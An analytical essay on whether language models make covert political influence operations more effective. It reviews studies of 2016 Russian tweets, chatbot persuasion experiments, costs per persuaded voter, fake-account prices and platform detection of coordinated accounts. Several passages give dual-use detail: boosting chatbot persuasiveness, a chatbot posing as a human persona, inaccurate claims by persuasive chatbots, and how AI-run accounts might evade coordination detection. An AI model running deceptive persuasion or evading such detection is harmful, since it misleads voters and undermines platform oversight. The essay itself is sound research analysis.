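The site's best-known success came from one carefully made fiction rather than from volume. The story claimed that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. That is enough for Category Five on Nimmo's scale. Wack and colleagues think the mass of rewritten news mainly served as a backdrop that made the site look like a working newspaper. Such a backdrop can help a planted story survive a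 quick check by a reader or an editor, but DC Weekly already had one when it was still copying articles.

Doppelganger, another Russian operation, experimented with AI on its own fake news outlets. CyberScoop reports that Meta's analysts had not seen real audiences on its platform amplify those outlets much. Meta has an interest in finding little amplification, but a large output with few readers is what the argument predicts.

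### Fixed attention and the rare hit

Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that the public's attention is limited, but an operator cares about its own share of that attention. An operation that supplies one in every thousand posts will supply nearly one in a hundred if it increases its output tenfold and everyone else's output stays the same. In practice, everyone else has language models too, and platforms decide which posts to show, so the operation's share of attention would rise by less than its share of posts, and perhaps not at all.

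Opportunities to distribute content are less fixed than the time audiences have to view it. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) says that opportunities to distribute synthetic content have expanded while the barriers to making it have fallen. People design much of this material to grab attention, follow algorithmic trends or rank high in search results, where software often processes it before a person sees it. Such content must displace something else in a feed, but not necessarily other propaganda.

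A better objection is that volume buys more chances of a rare hit. If each post has a probability $q$ of going viral, and one post's luck doesn't affect another's, the probability of at least one hit in $N$ posts is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

If $q$ is one in 10,000, a campaign of 1,000 posts has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one hit, and a campaign of 10,000 posts has about a 63 per cent chance. An operator who needs only one yacht story might find the larger campaign well worth the computing bill.

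The weakness in this objection is its assumption about luck, since extra posts add chances of a hit only if the operator also has accounts or outlets through which strangers might come across them, and platforms keep deleting those. Ten thousand posts from accounts that no real person follows may do no better than a hundred. DC Weekly's hit also fits the objection poorly, because it came from a story that its operators had made with care.

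A high volume of content might instead persuade through repetition. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) raises the possibility that operators could exploit this by having a model reword one message for many accounts.

Simon and Altay doubt that the effect survives outside the laboratory. It disappears when people distrust the source, and repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more but Democrats believe them less. They also cite an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) in which 1.7 million persuadable American voters were shown an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. But those were open advertisements with an obvious purpose. The experiment didn't test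 a covert campaign, in which the harbour pilot, the young mother and a dozen others would all appear to reach the same view independently.

### Who saw the Russian tweets of 2016

A study of a real influence operation gives unusually direct support to the claim that few people see such content and that those who do mostly agree with it. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied 1,496 Americans who had let researchers link their survey answers to their Twitter accounts. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. Eady and colleagues collected eight months of posts from every account these people followed, 1.2 billion in all, and searched for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as part of foreign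 influence campaigns.

A small share of users accounted for most of the exposures to Russian posts. About 63 per cent of the users had at least one Russian post in their timeline, which scales up to roughly 32 million Americans, but one per cent of the respondents (about 15 people) accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and ten per cent accounted for 98 per cent. Exposure to ordinary politics on Twitter was less concentrated. The top one per cent accounted for 24 per cent of exposures to news media and 37 per cent of exposures to politicians.

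In the last month of the campaign, respondents had on average about 4 Russian posts a day in their timelines, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent had none. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts went mainly to people already likely to vote for Trump. Real exposure must have been lower, because Eady and colleagues could measure only which posts were available in a timeline, not which ones people read.

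They then compared each person's answers before and after. They found no sign that exposure had moved people towards Trump or increased polarisation on eight policy issues, on ideology, or in how far apart people thought the candidates were. They also found no meaningful relationship between exposure and vote choice. They estimated that the posts changed Trump's vote by -0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from -1.15 to 0.78.

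Eady and colleagues' null result is less informative about opinions than about votes. For 17 of the 18 opinion measures, they could reject effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. The US field experiments on issue advertising that they cite for comparison found effects of about 0.01 standard deviations. The Russian posts could therefore have been several times as persuasive as a normal advertisement without this test detecting it.

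The possible effect on votes is more tightly limited. About 21 per cent of American adults used Twitter, so even if the posts had added 0.78 points to Trump's vote among all of them, they would have added about 0.16 points across the whole electorate. If all those votes had come from Clinton, the gap between the candidates would have moved by about a third of a point, less than half of Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. This rough calculation covers only Twitter, so it leaves out the hacked emails and Facebook, where 126 million people could have seen Russian content over two years.

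It also relies on a fair comparison. People were not randomly assigned to see the posts, and if those who saw them would otherwise have drifted away from Trump, a real effect could look like no change. The researchers also did not test turnout by itself, and their broadest measure combines staying at home with voting for the other candidate or a third party. Because a few heavily exposed Republicans drive the estimates, the null result is much better evidence of how badly the campaign was aimed than of what its posts would have done to undecided voters. Eady and colleagues say that a different audience could have produced a different result. They add that Russia's largest effect may have come from Americans' belief that the campaign had worked.

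Reaching people who already agree is a problem only if the operator wants to persuade. An operator who wants sympathisers to vote would target strong Republicans. Turnout was not tested, so that possibility remains open.

The narrow audience of 2016 was not inevitable. By election day, retweets made up 75 to 80 per cent of exposures, most of them from ordinary accounts that people had chosen to follow. Material that is more fun to share would travel further this way, and a language model might help to write it. But one per cent of the Russian accounts supplied 89 per cent of the Russian content in people's timelines. Nearly all the agency's accounts were close to useless, so giving them more to post would have been a waste of effort, even if the content were free.

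### Persuasion at scale

Simon and Altay argue largely from the weak effects of political campaigns, which have far more money than any covert operation. The 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion. Yet Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in a general election. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no effect on turnout, polarisation or what people thought of the candidates.

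These studies are strong, but they cover American general elections, which have famous candidates, loyal partisans and heavy advertising on both sides. A referendum on a port lease may have none of these, and voters who have never thought about the port may be easier to persuade. The effects also aren't always zero. Aggarwal and colleagues found small differences in turnout between groups of voters, and the operator of the port campaign needs to shift only one voter in a hundred.

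Simon, Altay and Mercier make a more general calculation. Because people read far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news before misinformation gained more readership overall. If someone reads 50 reliable articles for each misleading one, making the reliable articles 1 per cent more appealing offsets a 50 per cent improvement in the misleading ones. This is a sensible way to judge the health of a country's news. But an operator who wants 40,000 votes doesn't need misinformation to gain more than reliable news across the country, and better journalism about other subjects doesn't protect the port lease.

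The difficulty of persuasion also supports the argument less well than its proponents suggest. If exposure hardly changes anybody's mind, then buying more exposure is also poor value, and reach is not much of a bottleneck. Better writing can still be useful when persuasion rates are low, because tripling even a tiny rate triples the number of people persuaded.

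## How persuasive AI text is and what it costs to reach one voter

Language models might triple a tiny persuasion rate or barely change it, and several large experiments help show which is closer to the truth. In most of them, researchers ask people how much they agree with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, show some of them an argument, and compare the groups' answers. An effect of 6 points is an average, so everybody might have moved 6 points, or 6 people in 100 might have moved from one end of the scale to the other. These two cases could lead to very different results in a referendum.

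### Single messages

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 language models write 720 arguments about ten American policy issues. The models ranged from small ones that anybody can download to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading commercial systems at the time of the experiment, spring 2024. Of the 25,982 US adults in the sample, some read a model's argument of roughly 150 to 250 words, some read one by a human researcher, and a control group gave their opinions without reading anything.

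A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points. Bigger models did better, but each further improvement took a much larger increase in size. In an earlier version, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) give estimates that amount to

$$\text{effect} \approx 5.77 + 1.26 \times \ln(P/37.9)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in billions. Doubling a model's size adds about 0.87 points, whether it grows from 7 billion parameters to 14 billion or from 150 billion to 300 billion. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the leaders, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers.

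The likely reason is that the smaller models often failed at the basic task. The researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody. Persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3, and the leading models already scored 3. After adjusting for these scores, the researchers found no significant link between size and persuasiveness. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

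If that explanation is right, an operator whose posts used to be barely readable gained a lot from the first competent model and will gain much less from bigger ones. It would also mean that a small model running on the operator's own computer is good enough for writing posts, whatever rules the large AI companies set for their products. However, none of the 24 models was trained specifically to persuade, and a model with such training might do better.

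This was forced exposure, so the 5.77 points apply only to people who would read 200 words from a stranger.

### Conversations

Unlike a post, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant in the main groups had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model that tried to persuade them of a particular position.

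Other participants read a 200-word message written by one of the same models. GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further in conversation than with a message, an improvement of 41 per cent. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 per cent. These figures imply that a message moved people by about 7 points and a conversation by a little over 10. An operator would therefore get about the same total effect from three people reading a message as from two having a conversation.

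By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two studies of controversial American issues that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This doesn't rule out a modest advantage, and the British experiments were large enough to detect one, so conversation probably does help. The benefit may depend on how the chatbot argues.

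The British experiments also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Training also made a large difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be about the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from using a hundred times as much computing power to train a model.

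Small operators could use some of these methods. The researchers had a model with 8 billion parameters write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o.

The more persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average combination. With the most persuasive combination, the chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly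 30 per cent of them were inaccurate.

The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, its error rate rose but it did not become more persuasive. A covert operator may not care about the errors, but each one gives an opponent or a journalist something to refute.

Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. This is some evidence that people find such conversations engaging, though it comes only from people who had already signed up for a paid survey and started talking.

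Elections are a harder test than policy questions because most voters already have a preference. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. In the US part, 2,306 people (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*) exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The chatbots moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes of conversation, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

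Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they say realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. This comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump, so a 4-point movement could change far fewer than 4 votes in 100. The advertising figure also comes from field experiments, in which many people ignore the advertisements.

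The Massachusetts result is more relevant to a campaign like the one against the port lease. Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment there on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs and found double-digit effects. This fits the idea that voters are easier to persuade on questions they have hardly considered.

Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. A covert campaign would hide this, so its targets might be less guarded, but unlike the participants, they would not have agreed to be argued with.

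### Chatbots against trained persuaders

In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots were more persuasive than skilled people, a comparison that matters to an operator deciding whether to replace paid staff. The researchers ran a persuasion tournament with 1,154 members of the public and recruited about the top tenth. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research each and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The chatbots moved people 5.6 points further than the tournament's best performers, 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

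In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a chatbot or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the chatbot raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. This shows that chatbots can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when the stakes are small. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect from either.

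The chatbots' advantage came from the amount they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and they did no better than debaters who had by then received extra coaching.

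Instant, long replies can expose a covert operator. An account posing as a retired harbour pilot would look suspicious if it answered every question immediately with 300 words of statistics. To pass as a person, the software has to give up much of its advantage over skilled people. It would still be considerably more persuasive than ordinary staff, because the slowed-down chatbots had about twice the effect of untrained members of the public. Shorter replies might also suit a social media conversation better.

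The participants earned about £12 an hour and logged on during set four-hour periods to be matched with a partner. The experiments therefore show who persuades better once a conversation has started, but not who could get a voter to start one.

### The price of a conversation

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of that missing step. They studied Zaller's steps of receiving and accepting a message separately. To measure acceptance, they compared chatbots with campaign videos in two survey experiments with 10,417 Americans. To measure reception, they bought advertisements and calculated how much it cost to get people to talk to a chatbot.

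In the first experiment, one group watched an unrelated video, another watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, and a third discussed the policy with a chatbot built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot raised the share of people who supported the policy by 15.5 percentage points, and the teacher's video raised it by 15.7. Five weeks later, the effects were 6.9 and 7.0 points. For some participants the chatbot called itself Nicole, a 34-year-old teacher from El Paso, and for others it said it was an AI. This made no detectable difference to persuasion, which suggests that a fake human identity adds little once someone is already talking to the chatbot.

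The three-minute video was much longer than most political advertisements, so the second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and covered immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms, and opposition to a higher minimum wage. The chatbot did slightly better on wages and the advertisement did better on restrooms, but across the three issues they changed the share of supporters by almost exactly the same amount.

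Chen and colleagues' chatbots could probably have been more persuasive. Their instructions, drawn largely from training materials for door-to-door canvassers, were to listen, show compassion and keep each reply under 60 words. In the British experiments, a similar canvassing approach did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The chatbots in the second American experiment typically wrote 281 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the 2026 chatbots averaged in a single reply. A chatbot that supplied more facts might well have done better than the videos.

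To turn these effects into prices, Chen and colleagues divided the cost of one exposure by the share of people it persuades:

$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost per exposure}}{\text{share persuaded}}$$

They used a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, close to the average across three policy questions in the five-week follow-up. At that rate, 20 conversations produce one extra supporter, so persuading one voter costs 20 times as much as one conversation. They tried three ways of finding people to talk to.

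The first was to advertise the chatbot on Meta's platforms without offering payment. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one statement, or $3.63 per conversation. Running the model added about 5 cents to each, for a total of $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per persuaded voter.

They then offered a $1 gift card. The advertisements cost $96.35 and the gift cards $168, and 102 people typed something to the chatbot. That comes to $2.59 per person, or $2.64 including the cost of the model, and $53 per persuaded voter. At least 66 of the 168 gift cards must have gone to people who typed nothing. If only people who made at least two statements are counted, the number falls to 73 and the cost per persuaded voter rises to about $73, almost the same as without the gift card.

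Recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, costs about $2.39 per conversation, including fees and the cost of the model, or $48 per persuaded voter.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. Campaign professionals put the price at about $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents a view. The researchers assumed that in real life a video would have only 1 per cent of the effect it had in the survey. That reduces the 5-point effect to 0.05 points, or one extra supporter for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100. The chatbots therefore appear cheaper, at $48 to $74.

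### Applying the same discount to both

Chen and colleagues took the 1 per cent figure from a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals, who estimated how much of a video's measured effect would survive if it ran as a YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest because advertising often has very small effects in the field and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But they assumed that the chatbots would keep 100 per cent of their effect, which they acknowledge could overstate what chatbots would achieve.

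Replacing 1 per cent with the median answer changes the result completely. An advertisement would then have a lasting effect of 5 × 0.14 = 0.7 percentage points, and each persuaded voter would cost

$$\frac{\$0.05}{0.05 \times 0.14} = \$7.14$$

If the chatbots recruited through unpaid Meta advertisements also kept 14 per cent of their effect, each persuaded voter would cost

$$\frac{\$3.68}{0.05 \times 0.14} = \$525.71$$

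The same calculation gives these costs per persuaded voter for other discounts:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video advertisement | Chat, unpaid Meta advertisement | Chat, Meta advertisement with $1 reward | Chat, Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 | $53 | $48 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $123 | $88 | $80 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 | $377 | $341 |
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 | $5,280 | $4,780 |

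The published comparison uses the advertisement price from the bottom row and the chatbot prices from the top row. Within any single row, chatbots cost between 48 and 74 times as much as advertisements. The two formats were about equally persuasive in the surveys, so the gap comes from the price of exposure, which was 5 cents for a video and a few dollars for a conversation.

Chatbots probably retain more of their effect than advertisements do, however, because a person who types an answer must be paying some attention, while a video can play with nobody watching. But even if chatbots retain all of their effect, they are cheaper only if advertisements retain less than about 2 per cent, or about 1.4 per cent for the unpaid Meta conversations. That would require a figure close to the lowest of the 12 answers.

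There are also good reasons to expect chatbots to lose some of their effect. Chen and colleagues found signs in the transcripts that people on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people on Meta. The price for reaching unpaid participants is also based on everyone who typed at least one statement, whereas the typical survey participant took four turns. If chatbots keep half their effect, persuading one voter through advertisements that offer no payment costs $147, about 20 times the $7 for a video at the median discount.

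The $7 is not a reliable price either. At that price, $10 million of advertisements could create 1.4 million lasting supporters, which is hard to believe given how little campaign advertising has achieved in field experiments. In the experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, voters saw an average of 754 advertisements each. At 0.7 points per view, the total effect would have been more than 500 points on a scale with a maximum of 100. That experiment concerned candidates rather than a policy, but the first view of an advertisement surely has more effect than later ones. The experts also estimated the effect one day after viewing, but the calculation applies their estimate to an effect measured five weeks after viewing. Finally, a person who supports a policy in a survey has not necessarily changed their vote.

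A calculation from Chen and colleagues' data avoids most of the dispute over how much to discount persuasion estimates when applying them to advertisements. Their unpaid campaign reached 14,523 Meta accounts and produced 55 conversations, which would persuade about 2.75 people at a rate of one per 20 conversations. If they had spent the same $200 showing those accounts an argument instead of an invitation to chat, the argument would have had to persuade only about one person in 5,300 to do as well. A weak post might still fall short, but that rate is low compared with the effects of single messages in surveys.

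Running the model accounts for only 5 cents of the $3.68, so a free model would save a little more than 1 per cent. A more persuasive model would save more, because doubling the effect halves the cost per persuaded voter. But the most persuasive combination in the British experiments had about 1.7 times the effect of the average one. An improvement of that size would reduce that cost from $74 to about $44, which is far too little to close a 74-fold gap.

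### How many people would talk

The supply of willing people is also limited. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would cost roughly $260,000 and produce 5,500 extra supporters (110,000 × 0.05). These users also chose to do surveys for money, and too few of them may live near a port or in a marginal constituency for a campaign to target those groups.

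Meta has a much larger audience, but few of its users will have a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the $1 reward, 73 (about 0.9 per cent) typed at least two statements. If Meta showed the advertisement to 130 million American adults and they responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would have a conversation and about 57,000 would change their minds. At the trial's prices, this would cost a little over $4 million. Chen and colleagues consider 57,000 a likely upper limit, because a university placed the advertisements and people tend to respond better to universities than to other sponsors. An unknown group with a covert purpose would be less credible.

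Chen and colleagues cite YouTube's estimate that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people. With the 1 per cent discount, the campaign would win 21,000 supporters, fewer than the chatbots would win on Meta. With the median discount for both formats, the YouTube campaign would win about 294,000 supporters and the Meta chatbots about 8,000. Their judgement that advertisements are easier to scale is therefore much better supported than their estimate that chatbots are cheaper.

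The port campaign would run out of people willing to talk to the chatbot before it ran out of money. If all four million voters saw the invitation and 0.9 per cent accepted, it would have about 35,000 conversations. It needs a little over 40,000 voters to switch sides, so it would fall short even if the chatbot persuaded everyone it talked to. Paying more might raise the response rate, and people in a small country might be more curious about a local issue than Americans were about college tuition. But if the chatbot persuaded one person in every 20 conversations, the campaign would need 800,000 conversations, or one voter in five.

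These prices and response rates come from a sponsor that openly invited people to talk to an AI. A covert operator could avoid advertising costs by having fake accounts approach people directly or join existing discussions, but the campaign would then depend on how long those accounts last and whether anyone sees their posts.

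## Fake accounts and platform detection as limits on reach

A campaign that approaches voters through fake accounts instead of advertisements has to build those accounts before it can reach an audience. Someone has to register each one, give it a history that looks like a person's, and either attract followers or find other people's discussions to join. The account then has to survive until enough real people have seen its posts to justify that work. If a platform deletes it, the operator can post the same text from another account but loses the history and the followers. A campaign therefore still needs working accounts to distribute its text, even when the text is free to produce.

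### What an account costs

Most platforms text a code to a phone number before opening an account. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to these codes. Researchers at Cambridge built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index for *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*. The index tracks the daily price of a verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. According to its *Methodology*, the data come from a few large vendors, and the index gives more weight to prices where the vendors have more in stock.

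The cost of verifying a fake account varies widely by country. In the year to July 2025, it averaged $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the UK and 8 cents in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Japan and Australia have expensive SIM cards and require photo ID. The global average by platform was 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

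These are list prices, and some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21 per cent of the time and another's worked more than 90 per cent of the time. If a buyer pays 26 cents per attempt and gets no refunds, a working account costs about $1.24 from the first vendor and about 29 cents from the second.

Strict rules in one country protect it only on some platforms. WhatsApp and Telegram show people the phone number behind an account, so an operator needs local numbers to look local. On Facebook, an operator can use accounts registered in a cheaper country to post about an election anywhere. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of fake accounts rose by an average of 15 per cent on WhatsApp and 12 per cent on Telegram, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram.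 They attribute the rise to influence operations, which is plausible, but scammers and ordinary marketers may also buy more accounts around elections.

Ready-made accounts can be cheaper still. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest annual test by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which found average prices of 0.8 euro cents for an Instagram account, 1.3 for X, 7.2 for TikTok and 8.6 for Facebook. An Instagram account costs less than the average Instagram verification, probably because bulk sellers register accounts wherever codes are cheapest.

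The same team bought fake activity for its own nonpolitical posts. For €252, it received about 100,000 likes, comments, shares, views and follows from 30,011 fake accounts, or roughly four per euro cent. On X, €10 would buy 156,000 fake views. Buyers hope that these numbers will impress real users or raise the post in the platform's ranking, but the fake activity does not itself expose real people to the post. The experiment did not measure whether it has either effect.

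### The price of a real view

A simple model connects the price of an account to the audience it brings. Suppose an account costs $c$, its posts get $d$ real views a day, and the platform deletes it on any given day with probability $p$. It will last $1/p$ days on average and collect $d/p$ views, so

$$\text{cost per view} = \frac{c \times p}{d}$$

As an illustration, suppose a fake account costs $1, gets 20 real views a day and has a 5 per cent chance of deletion each day. On average, it lasts 20 days and gets 400 views, so each view costs $0.0025.

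| Change to the example | Real views per account | Cost per view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | $0.0025 |
| Account costs $2 | 400 | $0.005 |
| Daily chance of deletion rises to 10% | 200 | $0.005 |
| Daily chance of deletion falls to 1% | 2,000 | $0.0005 |
| 2 real views a day | 40 | $0.025 |
| 200 real views a day | 4,000 | $0.00025 |

A quarter of a cent per view is much less than the 5 cents that Chen and colleagues allowed for a YouTube advertisement, but many of the views may come from the same people. If the same 20 followers see the account's posts every day, the 400 views reach only 20 people, at 5 cents each. Reaching all four million voters in the port referendum this way would take 200,000 accounts, or more if any of them shared followers.

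In the model, an account also has an audience from its first day. If the operator must instead spend 30 days building a persona before any real person notices it, only about 21 per cent of accounts survive that long at a 5 per cent daily chance of deletion. The average account then yields 86 views, and each view costs 1.2 cents. At a 1 per cent daily chance, 74 per cent survive and the average account yields about 1,480 views. Cutting the deletion rate from 5 to 1 per cent therefore multiplies the audience by 17 if accounts need a month's preparation, compared with five if they work immediately. Faster deletion reduces the audience much more for an operator who develops believable characters than for one who posts spam from new accounts.

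The NATO test gives real values for $c$ and $p$. Five weeks after the purchases, the team checked how many of the fake accounts had disappeared. If a share $s$ disappears in 35 days at a constant rate, the probability that an account disappears on a given day is $1-(1-s)^{1/35}$. Multiplying this by the price of an account gives the daily cost of keeping one account online by replacing it whenever it disappears.

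| Platform | Price of an account (euro cents) | Gone after five weeks | Implied daily deletion rate | Cost per account per day (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 8.8% | 6.3 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 2.3% | 0.26 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 2.3% | 0.15 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 1.4% | 0.12 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 4.8% | 0.06 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 0.1% | 0.008 |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 0.7% | 0.006 |

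X deletes more than twice the share of fake accounts that Facebook does, but replacements on X are so cheap that keeping an account online for a day costs half as much. Only VKontakte, a Russian network, combines high prices with frequent deletion. But sellers use these accounts to supply likes and comments in bulk. A persona with a history and followers costs more to create and may last for a longer or shorter time.

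Outside VKontakte, a fake account costs a fraction of a cent per day, so obtaining one is hardly an obstacle. Getting real views is a more serious obstacle, and neither the index nor the NATO test measured them. In the Russian campaign that Eady and colleagues studied, a handful of accounts produced most of the posts that reached people's timelines. An average of 20 views a day per account could therefore come from one account with a large audience and 99 with almost none. Deleting the first would reduce the campaign's reach far more than deleting the other 99.

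Advertising avoids the need for followers. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran advertisements from accounts they had bought, and for €130 they received 206,234 views, or about 63 cents per thousand. The platforms delivered the advertisements, so some of the viewers were presumably real people. They don't seem to have been very interested, since the advertisements got only 200 likes, about one per thousand views. Still, an operator with money and no followers would probably get more from one working advertising account than from hundreds of ordinary ones, which makes a platform's checks on advertisers at least as important as its checks on new users.

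### How platforms find coordinated accounts

Investigators mostly look for groups of accounts that are too similar to be independent. Suppose one user in 1,000 reposts any given post. If an account has reposted five posts, the chance that an unconnected account reposts the same five is one in $1000^5$, or one in a thousand trillion. A match like that almost certainly means the accounts have something in common.

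Accounts may share the same posts for innocent reasons. Among devoted supporters of one politician, perhaps one in ten reposts each thing she writes. The chance that a given supporter reposts the same five posts as a suspect account is then one in 100,000, so among 100,000 supporters about one will match by luck. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, acknowledge that genuine grassroots campaigns also act in bursts and are difficult to tell apart from malicious ones. Investigators therefore combine several kinds of evidence, including whether accounts repeatedly post within seconds of each other, keep the same working hours, or share a network connection, a means of payment or a device. Real supporters rarely log in from the same device.

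Judging posts one at a time works less well because operations write only a small share of all posts. If 100 of 10,000 posts about a port come from a campaign, a detector that catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 95 fake posts and 495 genuine ones. About five in six flagged posts will therefore be genuine. A language model's style is also weak evidence, because real voters use the same models to write. Some campaigns post nothing false, so fact-checking their posts would not expose them.

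Platforms also limit the size of a campaign when they look for coordination between accounts. Suppose a network has 100 accounts that each get 20 views a day, and the platform deletes 5 per cent of the remaining accounts daily. The network will collect 40,000 views before it is gone. If doubling the network makes it twice as conspicuous and raises the deletion rate to 10 per cent, the 200 accounts will also collect 40,000 views. The operator gets the views sooner but pays for twice as many accounts. Checking posts individually doesn't limit size in this way, because a post's chance of failing doesn't depend on the number of accounts. Platforms also tend to delete a network all at once. The average loss may be the same as if accounts disappeared one by one, but a campaign that loses every account in the week before a vote has no time to rebuild.

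Outsiders can also find coordination, though they see less than the platforms do. Alliance4Europe's *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X* describes how the research firm Trollrensics and the Dutch broadcaster RTL mapped who reposted popular posts about the Dutch election of October 2025. They identified more than 550 fake accounts and traced at least 225 of them to Nigeria. Trollrensics found some of the same assets active again around the Hungarian election six months later, so identifying the network had evidently not ended it.

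### Whether AI makes accounts harder to find

AI could make fake accounts last longer. Schroeder and colleagues argue that groups of AI-run accounts can avoid the similarities that gave away older bots, because a language model can vary each account's wording, slang and posting rhythm. This argument is a forecast, not a measurement of how long such accounts survive, and varied wording does not hide a shared device or payment method. They do not expect any defence to stop every attack, but they want detection to make attacks more complicated and expensive, which in the model means raising $c$ and $p$.

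Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues include some early evidence from the detection company Cyabra, which compared fake accounts from 2018–2023 with newer ones. The older accounts mostly interacted with each other, while the newer ones more often comment under posts by journalists and influencers, with replies that fit the conversation. This could weaken the evidence of coordination and raise $d$, since the accounts gain access to the journalists' and influencers' audiences. In discussions of a Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, Cyabra classified 22 per cent of 3,622 profiles as fake. However, Cyabra sells detection, and outsiders can't easily check its classification. It also doesn't report how many people read the comments.

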